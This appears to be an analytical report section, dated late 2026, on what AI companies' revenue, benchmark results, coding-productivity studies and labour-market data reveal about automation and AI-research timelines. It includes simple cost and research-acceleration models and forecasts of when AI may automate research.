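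Anthropic's net revenue retention of about 900 percent is ambiguous in the same way. Lorica attributes it to customers expanding from small starting points. Suppose a firm buys seats for 20 programmers at $1,200 each, $24,000 in total, and a year later spends $216,000. Net revenue retention for that customer is 900 percent. The firm may have bought the same seats for 180 programmers, which is more assistance. Or the original 20 may now each use $10,800 of AI, which suggests that agents are doing a lot of work on their own. Telling these cases apart requires data on spending per user.

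Anthropic has tried to measure the split more directly in its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude. A Claude model sorts sampled conversations by pattern. If the user hands over a whole task, or only passes back error messages, the conversation counts as automation. If the user refines the work together with Claude, asks for explanations or has Claude check something, it counts as augmentation, which is close to what this section calls assistance. In the September 2025 report, automation made up 77 percent of business use through Anthropic's programming interface and about half of conversations in the Claude app. By the January 2026 report, its share in the app had fallen to 45 percent.

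These percentages are shares of conversations, not revenue, and the classifier cannot detect whether someone later rewrites the result. Both reports also cover use before the 2026 revenue surge. Still, they suggest that businesses that connect Claude to their own software delegate more than people who chat with it, and those businesses pay mostly by use.

### Spending as much as a salary

The heaviest use of AI is inside the AI companies. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. Over 250 working days, that is $600,000 a year, more than 600 times the average for Anthropic's non-coding Enterprise users. If OpenAI spends 30 cents to deliver each dollar of AI at list prices, roughly Anthropic's recent figure, its own cost is about $180,000 a year, which is still a professional salary.

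Researchers still choose the agents' tasks, though, and finish or discard the ones that fail. OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed, unaided, 46 percent of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. The success rate was 79 percent for monitoring training runs and 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to customers. Spending at this level is therefore evidence that AI does valuable work, but not that it can replace the person who assigns that work.

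OpenAI also has unusual reasons to spend so much. Its researchers know the models well, and faster research could be worth billions of dollars to the company. An insurer would need a much better success rate, or much cheaper agents, before it spent the same amount on each claims handler.

### Do the results match the spending?

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients had paid people to do. It measures how often the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's. The projects extend well beyond programming to fields such as architecture, product design and video animation. At first, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21 percent for two slightly older models, its own Claude Opus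 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

An increase like this can start a market suddenly. In a hypothetical case, a freelancer charges $600 for a project, while an agent costs $20 to try and its work costs another $50 to check. If the agent's work isn't good enough, the client hires the freelancer anyway.

expected cost = $70 + (1 − success rate) × $600

At a success rate of 2.5 percent, the expected cost is $655, so trying the agent wastes money. At 41.3 percent, it is about $422, a saving of 30 percent. The agent becomes worth trying once it succeeds on about 12 percent of projects. Clients could therefore go from paying nothing to paying for many attempts within a year, although AI would still fail at most of the work. If checking cost $300, as it might for an architect's drawings, the agent would have to succeed on 53 percent of projects, and even the best model would not be worth trying.

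Studies of programmers show that AI can increase activity much more than results. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests (proposed changes to the code) per developer did double, and the share that developers later reversed did not rise. This is good evidence that the additional code was not simply worse. But Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose research MIT Sloan described in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent and software releases by only 30 percent, and that downloads did not rise to match.

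The two results are compatible because, between a pull request and a release, people still have to review the changes, fit them together and decide what is worth releasing. At the upper figure, each release involved 2.8 / 1.3 ≈ 2.2 times as much coding activity as before. A company that sells AI by the token earns money from that activity even if its customers release little more software, so coding revenue can overstate how much finished work AI has automated.

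Some spending produces nothing useful. An AI consultant told Axios that a client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month. That would have been about an eighth of Anthropic's monthly revenue at its May run rate, so one consultant's word is not enough to establish it. Smaller such accidents are easy to imagine, because a stuck agent can keep using tokens while nobody is watching.

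### The labour market

National employment figures show little sign of large-scale automation. The US unemployment rate was 4.0 percent in November 2026, though hiring had stalled and payrolls fell by 6,000, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month in a country with roughly 160 million payroll jobs. Goldman thinks AI is holding down employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of the technology industry. It also estimates that construction employment connected with data centres is 319,000 jobs above trend.

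The layoff count could be too high or too low. A company may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, because this sounds better to investors than weak sales. Another may leave posts empty as people resign, which isn't counted as a layoff.

Present revenue is also too small to have much effect on these totals. Suppose customers spend half of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined $121 billion run rate on automated work, at $50,000 for a year of one person's labour. That is the work of about 1.2 million people worldwide, and some of it is work nobody would have paid a person to do. People holding either view should therefore expect a calm labour market in 2026, so its calm is weak evidence for one view over the other. If the run rate reached $1 trillion with the same mix, AI would be doing the work of 10 million people. Stable employment in every exposed occupation would then suggest that AI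 was mostly adding to human work instead of replacing it.

### Is coding a special case?

People with long timelines can reasonably object that programming is unusually easy to automate. A program either passes its tests or fails them, which gives AI companies a clear training signal and customers an easy way to check the result. By contrast, a mistake in a contract may go unnoticed until the parties end up in court years later. Automation could therefore go very far in software and still spread slowly elsewhere.

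Lorica adds that demand may differ between programming and other occupations. Venture investors say that a company's first customers often do not represent the wider market, and programmers have been unusually keen to adopt AI. Firms may also build more software when it becomes cheaper to produce, whereas an insurer that processes claims faster still has the same number of claims. AI revenue per occupation might therefore be lower outside programming, even if AI automated the work just as well. But automation should be easier to see in headcount in those occupations, because it creates no extra work to keep people busy.

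Sacra cites one early example from outside software, in which the consulting firm PwC reported that an underwriting process went from 10 weeks to 10 days. PwC sells services built on Claude, so it has an interest in reporting such gains. The figure also measures elapsed time, much of which an application may have spent waiting in a queue, so it doesn't show how much labour was saved.

The usual reply to the objection is that coding matters more than other occupations because it speeds up AI research. If AI that writes software helps build better AI, the better AI may learn to do the other work. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to use its AI this way. On this view, revenue from automated coding is informative about timelines even if no insurer or law firm has automated anything yet.

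### From revenue to automated research

The AI Futures Project's model connects revenue to this process. Since it has revenue growing tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a guess about revenue at the time of the first automated coder gives the required score:

required score = current score + 15 × log₁₀(revenue at automated coder / current revenue)

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project put the current score at 161, rising by 15 points a year, and Anthropic's run rate was about $65 billion. If an automated coder arrives when revenue reaches $1 trillion (an invented figure), the required score is about 179, which is 1.2 years away at that pace. If it arrives at $10 trillion, the required score is about 194, which is 2.2 years away. A tenfold difference in the revenue assumption therefore changes the date by only one year, or by about 1.3 years if revenue grows sixfold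 annually, the middle of the group's preferred range.

In the model, the required score determines when AI can do the full range of coding tasks. The share of tasks AI can do rises along an S-shaped curve as capability improves. The curve's shape also depends on how much AI speeds up programmers today and how much harder the hardest tasks are than the rest. As the share rises, research speeds up, so capability grows faster and, through the same relationship, so does revenue.

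METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, a February 2026 note by Thomas Kwa, helps explain the last steps. If AI does a fraction f of research tasks almost instantly, people can concentrate on the rest, which multiplies their effective labour by 1 / (1 − f). Research also needs computing power, so the model raises this factor to the power α, which Kwa's assumptions put between about 0.1 and 0.35. The table uses α = 0.3 and holds computing power constant.

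| Share of research tasks automated | Effect on labour | Effect on research speed |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.3x | 1.1x |
| 50% | 2x | 1.2x |
| 90% | 10x | 2x |
| 99% | 100x | 4x |

Kwa estimated that AI could automate between 25 and 50 percent of AI research tasks in January 2026. In this model, automation on that scale barely speeds up research, which accelerates a lot only when AI can do nearly everything. The same level of automation could easily support tens of billions of dollars in coding revenue. Someone with a long timeline can therefore accept that AI has automated much of programming and still expect the remaining tasks to hold research back.

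More recent evidence favours the reply. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, though it would not be surprised by anything from 1.3x to 3x. It guessed that AI had caused roughly 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone had raised the pace of progress by a factor of 1.7. Under Kwa's formula with α at 0.3, AI would need to have automated about 83 percent of research tasks to do this. Even the most aggressive of the AI Futures Project's August forecasts had put the chance of an acceleration that large by November below 4 percent.

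The group's timelines changed a lot as a result. All of its forecasters now think that a superhuman AI researcher, roughly one that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI, will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Their most important source was the METR estimate. Revenue would have been a poor guide to this change, because Anthropic's revenue growth had fallen by two-thirds in the quarter before. Coding revenue is relevant to timelines because of its connection to automated research, so forecasters who can measure automated research directly have less need of revenue data.

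Lifland and colleagues still have to assume that faster AI research leads fairly quickly to AI that can do other jobs. Erdil would reply that real-world data and computing power determine how quickly this happens, and Patel would reply that the models cannot learn on the job. Neither objection depends on how quickly AI companies write code.

A comment on the AI Futures Project's April update suggests a simpler test of whether AI coding revenue is about to overtake the combined income of all software engineers. With 30 million programmers earning $40,000 each, that income is $1.2 trillion. Even if the whole $121 billion combined run rate came from coding, it would be about a tenth of that. But missing this threshold would not prove that programming still needed people, because AI that did all the programming would probably cost much less than the programmers, so coding revenue might level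 off well below their income.

### Automation across unrelated occupations

Revenue is most informative when automated work spreads to occupations that have little in common. Coding, bookkeeping and insurance claims require different knowledge, records and ways of catching mistakes. If AI takes over large parts of all of them within a few years, the ease of checking code cannot explain it. The table compares three ways AI companies might earn $100 billion a year by the end of 2028. The percentages are judgements.

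| Source of the $100 billion | Short-timeline view | Long-timeline view | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscriptions to assistants | 90% | 85% | 1.1 to 1 for short |
| Automated programming | 85% | 60% | 1.4 to 1 for short |
| Automated work in five unrelated occupations, $20 billion from each | 50% | 8% | 6 to 1 for short |

The third pattern would raise a 20 percent probability of a short timeline to about 60 percent, while the same revenue from subscriptions would raise it to only 21 percent. So far, agents' ability to do such work has spread further than customers' spending on it. Agents now complete two-fifths of the Remote Labor Index's varied projects, yet Anthropic's non-coding Enterprise users still spend less than $900 a year each. That gap could close quickly if it is only a delay in adoption, or last for decades if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about how slowly organisations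 change.

AI companies could also earn revenue in five occupations without timelines being short if, as Patel expects, they keep training models for one skill at a time, such as claims handling and then bookkeeping. His explanation would fail if one general model took on several of these jobs within months, with little training specific to any of them.
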